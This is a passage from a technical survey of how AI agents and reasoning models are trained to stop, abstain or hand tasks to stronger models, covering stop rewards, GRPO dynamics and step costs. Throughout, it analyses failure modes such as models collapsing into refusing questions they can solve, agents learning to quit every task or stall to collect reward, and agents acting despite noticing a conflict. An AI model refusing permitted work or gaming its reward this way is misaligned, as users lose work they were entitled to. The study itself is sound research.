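*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) applies the theory to a model that reasons in text before answering. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. At any token, the system may instead stop and earn a fixed reward, for example because a person or a stronger model will take over.

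Their rule is to stop as soon as the value falls below *s*. The value is the reward the model can expect if it carries on to the end in its usual way. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is the probability that the final answer will be correct. If *s* is 0.3, the model stops when that probability drops below 30%.

The rule provably never earns less on average than letting the model finish every answer, or than stopping at once, which earns *s*. It earns strictly more than finishing every answer if the value can fall below *s* along the way. The rule also does at least as well as a single check made before the model begins, but it can earn less than a single check at a later fixed position, because an attempt's value may dip below *s* and recover before the check. The shortfall is at most the average amount by which the value of such attempts exceeds *s* at the check. These results assume that the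 system knows the value exactly.

In practice, the system has to estimate the probability that a solution will turn out correct. Davidov and colleagues let a model write many complete solutions and marked each right or wrong. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the final mark from the model's internal activations at every token. Every token in a solution has the same training target, so one set of finished solutions supplies examples for every point at which the system might stop. If the probe is flexible enough, this training recovers the true probability. The model itself doesn't change, because the probe stops it from outside.

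The tests used two small models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when the system stopped 90% of attempts. The accuracy figures in the last three columns cover only the answers the model finished.

| Model | Accuracy with no stopping | Stopping at any token | Best single check before starting | Best single check after 100 tokens |
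|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 69% | 75% |

Checking every token is clearly better than a single check at separating good attempts from bad ones. But accuracy on finished answers doesn't count the correct answers lost by stopping. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3-mini finishes 10 and gets about 6 right, but it would have got 16 right without stopping. About 60% of the attempts that would have succeeded are therefore false aborts. For Qwen the figure is about 79%. Stopping this often beats never stopping only if each stop is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer for Phi-3-mini and 0.38 for Qwen.

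Both models already answer 87% or 88% of the easier GSM8K school problems correctly. Stopping a tenth of attempts raised accuracy on the rest to 92%, but four or five of every ten stopped attempts would have been right.

The rule, which checks every token, also saved computation, though less than deciding from the question alone. When the system stopped 10% of attempts, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question. When the system stopped 90%, the rule saved 92% to 95% as many. On average, it stopped attempts in the first half of the text.

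The reward in this framework does not penalize token use, so the lesson of the repair example applies. With an exact value estimate, the system would get the most reward by letting the model write its whole answer and only then deciding whether to submit it. The rule stops earlier because it compares *s* only with the value of finishing the answer, not with the option of continuing and stopping later. Davidov and colleagues did not compare the rule with a decision made at the end. Their fixed checks came before the first token, or after 20 tokens on the easier problems and 100 on the harder ones.

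### Does the guarantee hold for agents?

Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is optimal, meaning that no other way of stopping could earn more reward. The proof depends on strong assumptions, which the conference's lay summary of *Knowing When to Quit* calls "idealized". The value estimate must be exact, there must be no penalty for drifting from a reference model, and the model must already be the best possible one at completing answers.

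The last condition removes most of the problem. A model chooses every token it writes, so the best possible model writes a correct answer whenever one exists. In the proof, the value at each point therefore equals the highest reward that any continuation could reach. This value never changes along the model's path, so the system either stops before the first token or never stops, and the theorem covers only models that have no reason to stop partway through.

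An agent doesn't control what its tools return, so the value of its run rises and falls with the results. Even a perfect agent cannot make a search find a file that isn't there. Suppose an agent has a 0.3 chance of success, the reward for stopping is 0.5, and the agent is about to look for a backup copy of a lost database. With probability one third, the backup exists and the chance of success rises to 0.9. Otherwise it falls to 0, so the average is still 0.3.

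Under Davidov and colleagues' rule the agent stops at once, because 0.3 is below 0.5, and earns 0.5. If it looks for the backup first, it carries on when the backup exists and stops when it doesn't. It then earns

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.63.

Waiting is better as long as the penalty for the turn is less than 0.13. The one-turn comparison also fails here, because looking for a backup cannot itself complete the task. An agent has to look at least two turns ahead to see the benefit.

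The optimality result therefore depends on text generation having no random observations. If the two outcomes were two words that a perfect model could write next, it would write the one that led to success, and its value would have been 0.9 from the start. An agent cannot choose which random reply a tool returns, so the proof cannot assume that it gets the better one.

The weaker results do carry over, because their proofs only need averages over what might come next, whether a model or a tool produces it. In the backup example, the rule earns 0.5, more than the 0.3 from never stopping. Checking once after the search would earn 0.63, so the rule loses 0.13, which is exactly the permitted shortfall of 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.5). Stopping when the value falls below *s* is better than never stopping, but it can miss an opportunity that one quick turn would have revealed.

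Real language models choose words partly at random and sometimes correct themselves, so the value can recover in plain text too. For both models and agents, the rule is safe when a low value cannot recover. That is the case for an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file, but it may not be for one that is still waiting for a search result.

Agents also face a stopping problem within a single turn, when they decide how long to think before acting. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so further thinking gives it no new observations, only more of its own text. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, trained a small network to decide when a model has thought enough to act. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the method used 42% fewer reasoning tokens and completed 42.8% of tasks, compared with 43.0% with full reasoning.

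Here, however, "stopping" means ending the thinking and taking an action, and training rewarded the network for reaching the same action the model would have chosen after thinking at full length. If that action is another attempt at an impossible purchase, the method reaches it sooner. Shorter thinking reduces the waste in a run that cannot succeed, but it doesn't end the run in fewer turns.

### Handing over to a stronger model

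A rule that accounts for the option to wait has to solve the Bellman equation, or something close to it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) does this for a small model that can pass a question to a larger one partway through its answer. At each token, the method uses the small model's uncertainty, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, to update a Bayesian estimate *b* of the chance that its answer will be right. The method works backwards from the last token to compute how low *b* must fall at each point before handing over is the better choice.

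Shaikh counts costs, but they translate into the terms used above. In the simulation a wrong answer costs 1, handing over costs 0.15, and the larger model is right 90% of the time. Handing over therefore earns 1 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.75, the equivalent of *s*. Each token costs 0.002, the equivalent of *c*, and answers are 40 tokens long. At the last token the small model can submit its answer, worth *b*, or hand over, worth 0.75. At each earlier token the value is

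*V*(*b*) = max( 0.75, −0.002 + E[*V*′(*b*′)] ),

where *b*′ is the estimate after the next token.

For comparison, Shaikh also tried a simpler rule that compares handing over now with finishing the answer alone. Under this rule, the small model hands over whenever *b* is below 0.75 plus the cost of the remaining tokens, which comes to 0.828 at the first token. Since the small model is right only 60% of the time, the rule sent 62% of questions to the larger model after a single token. The Bellman solution's threshold is only 0.02 early on, because one more token adds very little cost and helps to show whether the answer will be right. The threshold rises slowly to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the last token because no more evidence can arrive.

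The results for 40,000 simulated questions were:

| Policy | Correct answers | Cost of computing per question |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Larger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Hand over if better than finishing alone | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| One constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Bellman solution | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The Bellman solution handed over 40% of questions to the larger model, against 68% for the simple rule, and was both cheaper and more accurate. A constant threshold, tuned in advance, did almost as well. Shaikh points out that scores above the larger model's 90.1% are an artefact of the simulation, which gives that model the same 90% chance of being right on every question, however hard. The comparison still shows that a rule does worse when it ignores the option to wait.

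Waiting helps because the agent can respond differently to good and bad news, even though waiting doesn't make success more likely. On average, the next estimate equals the current one, as in the backup example, where the average stayed at 0.3. Shaikh compares waiting to an option on a share, which has value even if the share price is as likely to fall as to rise.

The right threshold can rise or fall during a run. When the token price was ten times higher, at 0.02, the threshold started near 1, so the small model should have handed over at once almost regardless of its estimate. The threshold fell to about 0.20 near token 37 and then rose again. Early on, the cost of all the remaining tokens is a reason to hand over, while the information they might bring is a reason to wait, and the balance shifts as the end approaches. A designer who fixes one threshold for a long run is therefore making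 an assumption about how these two considerations balance.

Whether stopping is the right decision depends on how accurately the agent's chance of success is estimated. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing answers look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over fewer questions, 37% instead of 47%, because it assigned high confidence to wrong answers. Changing the threshold cannot correct this kind of error.

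This is one reason to learn the estimate and the stopping rule separately. If the price of a token or the value of a handover changes, the estimate still holds and only the thresholds need recomputing. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) takes this approach to stopping a model's reasoning. It first trains a network to predict outcomes without reference to any price, then freezes the predictions and uses them to fit a stopping rule for each token price. Rewarding an agent directly for well-timed stops trains the estimate and the rule together, so a change in *s* or *c* may require retraining.

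Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short programming tasks. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, solved 62.3% alone, and the 7B version solved 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair solved 74.7% and used slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over solved 75% but used 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone. Tokens from both models count equally here, which understates the compute that handing over takes.

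The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so handing over was least useful on the hardest tasks, where the small model had the most reason to do it. A single stop reward for all tasks does not account for this. Davidov and colleagues likewise suggest letting the reward vary with the state of the attempt. The test covered one benchmark and one pair of models, and it did not use the Bellman solution. No one has yet measured how much looking ahead improves on a good constant threshold on real tasks. In the simulation, the difference was 0.2 percentage points.

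## What should a correct stop be paid, and what keeps agents from always taking it?

Anyone training an agent to stop must choose the size of the stop reward, *s*. If *s* is too low, the agent never stops. If it is too high, or if the agent can earn it on any task, the agent may learn to give up on work it could have finished. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with questions and puzzles, where stopping means declining to answer, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent deciding whether to continue.

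### What each reward teaches

A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for an attempt is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is positive only if *p* exceeds one half, so the model learns to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a refusal gets 0.5 instead, 2*p* − 1 must exceed 0.5, which raises the threshold to three quarters.

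A harsher penalty for errors also raises the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which goes back to work by Chow in 1970. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ and a refusal earns 0, trying has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of success, *p*, exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

| Success | Stop | Failure | Trying pays if the chance of success exceeds |
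|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.82 |

These schemes are more similar than they look. Adding 1 to each reward in the second row and halving the result gives 1 for success, 0.5 for a stop and 0 for failure. GRPO's scaling removes such differences, so both versions produce the same advantages. When success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the stop reward equals the threshold.

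Some teams treat the reward for refusing as a setting to tune. Davidov and colleagues use it to control how often the model abstains, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves it adjustable. Others vary the reward with the difficulty of the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and, before a correction, 1 − *p* for a refusal, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of success on that question. Similarly, *TIAR* (2026) gives a refusal 1 when every attempt at the question fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do.

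Rewarding a refusal with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of success, changes the size of the incentive but not the threshold if an attempt earns *p*, because the two rewards are still equal at one half. *TIAR* presents this reward as an answer to that fixed threshold. On a question with a 20% chance of success, a fixed reward of 0.5 makes refusing better by 0.3, and a reward of 0.8 makes it better by 0.6.

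### When quitting at once pays best

An agent can apply a threshold only if it can estimate its chance of success. Until it can, it may earn the most by responding to every task the same way. Suppose that 30% of the training tasks are infeasible, that the agent completes half of the others, and that success earns 1 and failure earns 0. An agent that always tries earns 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 on average. If stopping earns 0.5 on every task, feasible or not, an agent that quits on the first turn each time earns 0.5, so training favours quitting.

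If the trainer gives the 0.5 reward only for stopping on infeasible tasks, an agent that stops on every task averages 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, less than one that always tries. The table compares four policies under the two reward schemes.

| Policy | Any stop earns 0.5 | Only stops on infeasible tasks earn 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Quit every task at once | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Stop on infeasible tasks only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
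| Stop on every task it would fail | 0.675 | 0.50 |

When every stop is rewarded, an agent that learns to tell infeasible tasks from feasible ones gets no more reward than one that quits every task. The conditional scheme rewards that skill, but it gives 0 for stopping on a feasible task (last row), even if the task is beyond the agent or an early mistake has made success impossible. In both cases, the agent still has an incentive to keep trying.

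Even a reward given only for correct stops can favour quitting if too many tasks are infeasible. Suppose a share *f* of tasks is infeasible, the agent solves a share *a* of the rest, and a correct stop earns *s* while a solved task earns 1. Always quitting then earns more than never stopping when *f* × *s* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *a*. This fits the loss of accuracy that Shi, Zhao and Song found when half of their training problems were unanswerable. At that share, refusing everything earned 0.5, as much as a perfect solver that never refused. With 10% unanswerable, refusing everything would have earned 0.1, which is more than always answering would earn only if the model solved fewer than about 11% of the ordinary problems.

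The trainer can also make part of the reward depend on explaining why the task cannot be done. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if the model also correctly explains what is missing, which a second model judges against a reference. On answerable questions, the reward depends only on the accuracy of the answer. In the example with 30% infeasible tasks, an agent that quit every task without giving a reason would average only 0.09 per task. For agents, a pipeline such as FeasiGen could supply the reference explanations, because the tool it removed from each task is known.

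### How training gets stuck there

Models can learn to refuse everything even when a better policy exists. *KARL* (2026) reports this with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, the groups of attempts that most influence refusals contain only wrong answers and refusals, so refusing earns the highest reward in them. The model refuses more and more often, until every attempt in a group is a refusal and learning stops.

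GRPO's scaling speeds up the early shift toward always stopping. In a group of 16 runs where 4 stop, 12 fail and none succeeds, each stop gets an advantage of +1.68 and each failure gets −0.56. These figures are the same whether a stop earns 0.01 or 1 more than a failure, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which shrinks with the gap. So as long as stopping earns more than failing, the size of the stop reward matters only in groups where a run succeeds. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns 0, and one of the eight runs that carry on succeeds while the other eight stop, carrying on earns 0.125 on average, so any stop reward above 0.125 favours stopping.

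Some other algorithms keep the size of the gap. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to research questions on the web, subtracts the average reward of the other runs without dividing, so a stop reward of 0.01 would have very little effect.

The opposite distortion appears when most runs stop. Suppose 15 runs stop and earn 0 while one attempts the task. GRPO gives the attempt +3.75 if it succeeds and −3.75 if it fails, however large the penalty for failure is. As Che and colleagues point out, this replaces the designer's threshold for attempting a task with a 50% chance of success. A designer who set the penalty at 4.5 wanted the model to attempt only tasks with more than an 82% chance of success, but the update also encourages attempts at 60%.

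Che and colleagues also explain why the standard penalty for drifting from the original model may not prevent the collapse. The penalty should push a model that refuses everything back towards answering. But if the model answers with probability *g*, the reward and the penalty each push on that decision with a strength proportional to *g*(1 − *g*). Both pushes therefore become very weak as *g* approaches 0, and the model stays near total refusal for a very long time.

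Their analysis gives three conditions for the collapse. Answering every question must lose points on average, refusing must be an action the model chooses, and the questions must share a limited internal signal, so that learning to refuse hard questions also lowers the answer rate on easy ones. In the cases they analyse, removing any one condition prevents the collapse. The collapse isn't visible in the training curve, because the average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops making attempts that lose points.

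In Che and colleagues' live test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was refusing questions it could demonstrably still solve within ten training updates of the start. A model with 7 billion parameters eventually stopped doing this, in a single run. Their theory covers simplified policies. They leave open the case of ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer.

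Their fix removes refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for being correct, plus 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of this second term is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success, so the model gains nothing by always reporting 0. After training, the system withholds any answer whose *c* is below a threshold. In their tests, the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the confidence estimates all improved. An agent trained this way would have to use the compute needed to finish its runs during training.

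*To Answer or to Abstain* uses a simpler safeguard, which adjusts the reward for refusing during training. This reward falls towards −1 if the model refuses much more often than its estimated ability warrants, and rises towards 1 if it refuses much less often.

### Turning failed attempts into refusals

A reward for stopping has no effect on a model that never stops, because training can only reinforce actions the model takes. *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called CaRL (Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning). Davidov and colleagues have a different paper with the same main title.

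The experiments use Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. More numbers make the puzzle harder. In a first experiment, five open models almost never declined a puzzle unprompted. When a prompt encouraged Qwen3-32B to admit defeat, in 20% of cases it still attempted a puzzle it usually failed, and in 3.4% it declined one it usually solved. The futile attempts were two to three times as long as the refusals.

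CaRL rewards a correct answer with +1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. For every wrong answer the model gives in training, CaRL also creates a refusal. It keeps the model's reasoning up to the final answer, inserts a sentence admitting that the model cannot solve the problem, and has the model summarise how far it got. CaRL then adds this rewritten attempt, with a reward of 0, to the training batch alongside the original, which earned −1.

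Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and the 12 failures produce 12 refusals. The average reward over all 28 is −0.29. The refusals earn 0, which is above average, so training makes them more likely. If 12 attempts succeed and 4 fail, the average is +0.4, so training makes refusals less likely. The average crosses zero when half the attempts succeed, which is the threshold that the reward implies.

Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown with four, six and eight numbers, and also tested them on Sudoku, which was not in the training. They compared CaRL with four other kinds of training:

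- standard reinforcement learning, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else
- the three-level reward without invented refusals, with a refusal earning 0
- the same with a refusal earning 0.5 (8B only)
- supervised training on a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals.

The table gives the share of correct answers and what the paper calls the futile rate, which is the share of the remaining answers that were wrong instead of refusals.

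| Model and training | Countdown, correct | Countdown, futile rate | Sudoku, correct | Sudoku, futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| 8B, standard | 64.1% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| 8B, refusal earns 0 | 62.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% | 86.0% |
| 8B, refusal earns 0.5 | 63.4% | 98.0% | 45.3% | 78.0% |
| 8B, supervised | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| 8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
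| 14B, untrained | 63.3% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| 14B, standard | 56.4% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 83.0% |
| 14B, refusal earns 0 | 68.2% | 23.0% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| 14B, supervised | 63.1% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

Standard training nearly eliminated refusals on Countdown, as expected from Shi, Zhao and Song's results. The three-level reward alone did not help the 8B model, even when a refusal earned 0.5, which implied a 75% threshold, but it worked much better for the 14B model. Guan and colleagues attribute the 8B result to a shortage of refusals to learn from. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained 8B model declined more Countdown puzzles than the untrained 14B model (13.9% against 7.9%).

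Supervised training can teach a model to refuse without teaching it when to refuse. The model trained this way did well on Countdown but refused more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none. Models trained with CaRL still gave many wrong answers on Sudoku, and the 14B model's solve rate fell 5.9 points from its level before training. Its solve rate fell 7.1 points with standard training, so the refusals may not have caused the drop. On AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), the 8B model's accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points, and its responses became 16% and 25% shorter.

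CaRL inserts refusals just before the final answer, so each one follows a complete failed attempt. A refusal earns 0 whether it comes after 500 tokens or 5,000. The reward therefore trains the model to report failure honestly, but not to do so sooner. On the hardest Countdown puzzles, CaRL's responses averaged 6,156 tokens, about 13% fewer than with the reward alone. The paper reports a reduction of nearly 33%, but that is relative to supervised training, which produced the longest responses. An agent trained in the same way could use up its whole budget and change many files before reporting that the task was impossible.

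### Asking for the verdict before the work

A trainer can also score the decision to stop separately from the work. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. The original model first tried each question five times, and the results determined its label. During training, a choice that matched the label earned +1 and any other choice earned −1.

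This reward depends on whether the model can solve the question, so a model that can solve 80% of the training questions would get an average reward of −0.6 by delegating all of them. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt makes the same choice, so training started with questions on which the model's sampled choices differed.

The rule for labeling a question solvable determines how likely success must be before training favors an attempt. Mathematics questions were labeled solvable if the model got at least one of five attempts right. A model with a 13% chance per attempt does so about half the time, so the training encouraged it to take on questions that it fails 87% of the time. Multiple-choice science questions are easier to guess, so they needed at least three correct answers out of five, which puts the threshold at a 50% chance per attempt. A team that wants an agent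 to stop earlier can require more successes.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and scored the models' choices with the same averaged F1 that Lin and colleagues used. Training raised the scores from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 on mathematics and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 on science. On average, the models kept all of their original solving ability. Models given supervised training on the labels alone kept 34% of it on mathematics and 20% on science. Supervised models that also learned to write out their reasons kept most of it, but usually judged less accurately than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

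The choice took Qwen3-4B about 151 tokens per mathematics question and was slightly more accurate than sampling five full answers and checking whether they agreed (0.80 against 0.78). For an agent, such a check could prevent a long futile run, but it happens only once, before the work starts, so it cannot catch an obstacle that appears on turn 30. The labels also describe the model before training, which was harmless here because its solving ability hardly changed. This would matter if the same training also taught the agent to complete harder tasks.

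### Agents that operate screens

Agents that click and type on a phone or computer screen usually have an action for ending a task as a failure, but they rarely use it. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) took ordinary instructions paired with screenshots and changed each instruction so that an agent could not sensibly carry it out. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as "press the delete button to save the file". Others conflicted with the screen, such as "click the red button" when all the buttons were blue. The right response was to terminate and report the conflict.

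On average, the ten agents succeeded on more than 70% of the ordinary instructions and fewer than 10% of the conflicting ones. Some noted the conflict in their reasoning but clicked anyway. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-5.5 between recognizing a problem and stopping. Prompting GPT-5 to check feasibility before acting raised its success on self-contradictory instructions from 4% to 51%, with no loss on ordinary ones. Agents built specially for screens responded less consistently to the prompt. UI-Venus-1.5-8B, for example, rose from 1% to 2%.

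Huang and colleagues developed ConflictGuard, which adds the checking prompt and alters the model's internal activations while it runs, without training the agents to stop. They computed one direction in the activations that signals a conflict, using matched pairs of ordinary and conflicting instructions, and another that leads to terminating, using pairs of responses. When the conflict signal is strong enough, the system adds the termination direction. Across five open models, success on conflicting instructions rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, and success on ordinary ones fell from 75.8% to 73.2%.

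The condition for adding the terminating direction matters as much as the condition for giving a reward. Adding the direction on every input reduced success on ordinary instructions from 71% to 46% for one model and from 77% to 29% for another.

Most of these tests involved a single action. In a small trial of longer tasks, 50 of them feasible and 50 with a conflict that appeared only after several steps, Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of the conflicts correctly unaided, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. Obstacles that emerge during a task are evidently harder to spot, though the team had calibrated ConflictGuard only on single steps.

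### Penalties for giving up early

Other teams have the opposite worry, that agents in training give up on tasks they could learn to do. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileGUI-RL*, trained phone-operating agents with a reward that shrinks as a successful run gets longer. A failed run earns

−β × (1 − *n*/*N*),

where *n* is the number of turns taken, *N* is the maximum and β sets the size of the penalty. With a maximum of 25 turns, a failure at turn 5 costs 0.8β and a failure at turn 25 costs nothing.

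The formula applies to every failed run, even when the agent correctly reports that the task is impossible. On an infeasible task, the agent therefore gets the lowest reward for stopping as early as possible and the highest for using every turn. With this penalty, the agent can learn to stall, whereas it learns nothing from such tasks under the success-only reward.

Two features of the method limit the harm. Before training, the team used a language model to simulate the phone and kept only the 436 of 1,251 candidate tasks that the agent could complete in the simulation. The training also discards batches in which every run fails. The penalty should therefore act mostly on feasible tasks, where it still discourages an agent from stopping when its own mistake has made the task impossible to finish. Removing the simulation filter lowered success on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, by 1.5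 points for the 7B model and 3.8 points for the 32B model. These drops help explain why developers leave infeasible tasks out of training, but an agent cannot learn to stop on such tasks if it never trains on them.

The full method raised success on AndroidWorld from 22.0% to 30.0% for the 7B model and from 31.5% to 44.8% for the 32B model. It is unclear how much the early-exit penalty contributed, because the closest comparison replaced the whole reward with 1 for success and 0 for failure, which also removed the bonus for short successful runs.

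Tai and colleagues use a much milder penalty for agents that may take up to 75 turns. A language model grades the final answer from 0 to 1, and an unsuccessful run with fewer than three tool calls loses 0.1, though the total cannot fall below 0. A hasty answer worth 0.4 therefore drops to 0.3. If the grader gives 0 to a quick, correct report that the question cannot be answered, the penalty does not lower its reward, but the report still earns nothing. The reward also subtracts 0.1 for repeating searches and, in unsuccessful runs, for getting stuck in repeated phrases, which discourages some forms of futile persistence.

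Training examples can also cause early quitting. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2026) trained a small web agent, Qwen3.5-4B, by supervised learning on about 3,100 short demonstrations, most of them showing a single skill such as setting a filter. Its success rate on single-skill tasks rose from 55% to 80%, but on whole tasks it began to declare itself finished far too soon. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, the median run fell from 100 steps to 14 and the success rate from 17.9% to 8.6%.

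The team then retrained the agent without the final step of each demonstration, in which the agent declares that it is done. It no longer quit early, and on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, it used all 40 of its allowed actions in 96% of runs. But its success rate there was 22.5%, compared with 20.3% when it was trained with the final steps, a difference well within chance. Longer runs did not help because the agent still could not chain its skills together. Adding a second model to split each task into steps raised success to 36.4%. A penalty for early exits might likewise have made runs longer without increasing the number of completed tasks.

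### Matched feasible and infeasible tasks

A trainer can include both feasible and infeasible tasks and reward the right response to each, rather than penalising every early stop. The tasks should come in pairs that differ only in what makes one of them impossible. For example, if the same booking task appears with and without a payment tool, the agent has to check for the tool. If the infeasible tasks were all about databases and the feasible ones all about travel, the agent could learn to quit whenever it saw a database.

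When each task has a feasible and an infeasible version, the agent earns 1 for completing the feasible one, *s* for stopping on the infeasible one, ideally with the right reason, and 0 otherwise. If both versions are equally common, an agent that completes half the feasible tasks earns 0.25 on average by never stopping and 0.5 × *s* by always stopping, so *s* should start below 0.5. This limit rises as the agent completes more of the feasible tasks.

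Under GRPO, the agent must also be able to complete the feasible version of a task at least some of the time. On the infeasible version, training rewards any run that stops. On the feasible version, it discourages stopping only if at least one run in the group succeeds. If none does, the group has no effect on training, so the agent learns only to stop. FeasiGen's tasks would suit a strong agent, but a weaker one would need easier tasks.

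Mistaken labels weaken the method, and they turned up both in FeasiGen and in the training set of Shi, Zhao and Song. When a task is wrongly labelled infeasible, the trainer rewards the agent for abandoning work it could do and gives it no reward for finishing.

Matched pairs also don't cover feasible tasks that are too hard for the agent. One remedy would be a small reward for any honest stop and a larger one for a correct stop on an infeasible task. In the earlier example with 30% infeasible tasks, rewards of 0.1 and 0.5 would give an agent that quit every task an average of 0.22, less than the 0.35 from always trying. On a task it knew to be feasible, the agent would stop only when its chance of success fell below 10%. None of the teams above tested this combination.

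## What does a charge for every step teach an agent?

Since a flat stop reward gives an agent no reason to stop early, some part of the reward has to depend on time. Designers have three common ways to arrange this:

- A step cost subtracts a fixed amount *c* for every turn.
- A discount multiplies the final reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, for every turn, so a reward earned after *T* turns shrinks by a factor of γᵀ.
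- An efficiency multiplier scales the final reward by a factor that depends on the length of the run, and usually leaves short runs alone.

The table shows what each does to a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Run | Step cost of 0.01 | Discount of 0.99 | Multiplier that loses 0.02 per turn after turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at turn 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Completed at turn 40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
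| Failed at turn 20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed at turn 40 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The step cost, the discount and the multiplier all favour quick successes over slow ones. Only the step cost also favours quick failures over slow ones, because a failure earns a reward of 0, which the discount and the multiplier leave unchanged.

### Discounting as a risk of being cut off

*SLEA-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents with stored experience, gives the discounted reward at turn *t* as γ^(*T*−*t*) × *R* for a run whose only reward, *R*, comes at the end. *R* is 0 for a failed run, so the discounted reward is 0 however long the run lasts.

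A discount has the same effect as a constant risk that a crash will end the run with no reward. If that risk is 1 − γ after each turn, the run survives *T* turns with probability γᵀ, so its average reward is γᵀ × *R*, the same as with the discount. With γ = 0.98, the risk is 2% per turn, and a run of 50 turns survives 36% of the time.

A discount penalizes continuing least when a run is hopeless, so it is poorly suited to teaching agents to abandon such runs. With a step cost *c*, the value of continuing in the Bellman equation is −*c* + E[*V*′]. With a discount instead, it is γE[*V*′], which equals E[*V*′] − (1 − γ)E[*V*′]. The discount therefore works like a step cost of (1 − γ)E[*V*′], which is proportional to the reward the agent expects. With γ = 0.98, this step cost is 0.02 when success is certain and zero when the run is hopeless and stopping earns 0.

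A stop reward helps because discounting makes it worth less the longer the agent waits, even when the task is hopeless. With γ = 0.98 and no stop reward, the repair agent in the earlier example never stops. With a stop reward of 0.3 it stops after 16 failed turns, and with 0.5 it stops after 12. A step cost of 0.02 stopped it after 12 turns without a stop reward.

Oh and Lee worked out how much a discount requires an agent to gain by waiting, for StreamStop, their method of cutting short the reasoning before each action. Stopping at checkpoint *t* earns γᵗ if the action matches the one from full-length reasoning, and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a match is ρ₁ at checkpoint *t*₁ and ρ₂ at a later checkpoint *t*₂, waiting is at least as good as stopping when

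(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) ≥ −log γ.

With γ = 0.98, the right-hand side is 0.0202, so the probability must grow by about 2% of its current value per checkpoint. A probability of 50% must reach 51% after one checkpoint and about 61% after ten.

This threshold applies to reasoning within a single turn, where waiting long enough always produces a match because full-length reasoning matches itself. An agent on an infeasible task can wait forever without succeeding. The threshold also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If ρ were the chance of completing a task, a rise from 1% to 1.02% would justify another turn just as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. The rule therefore sets no minimum chance of success below which an agent should give up.

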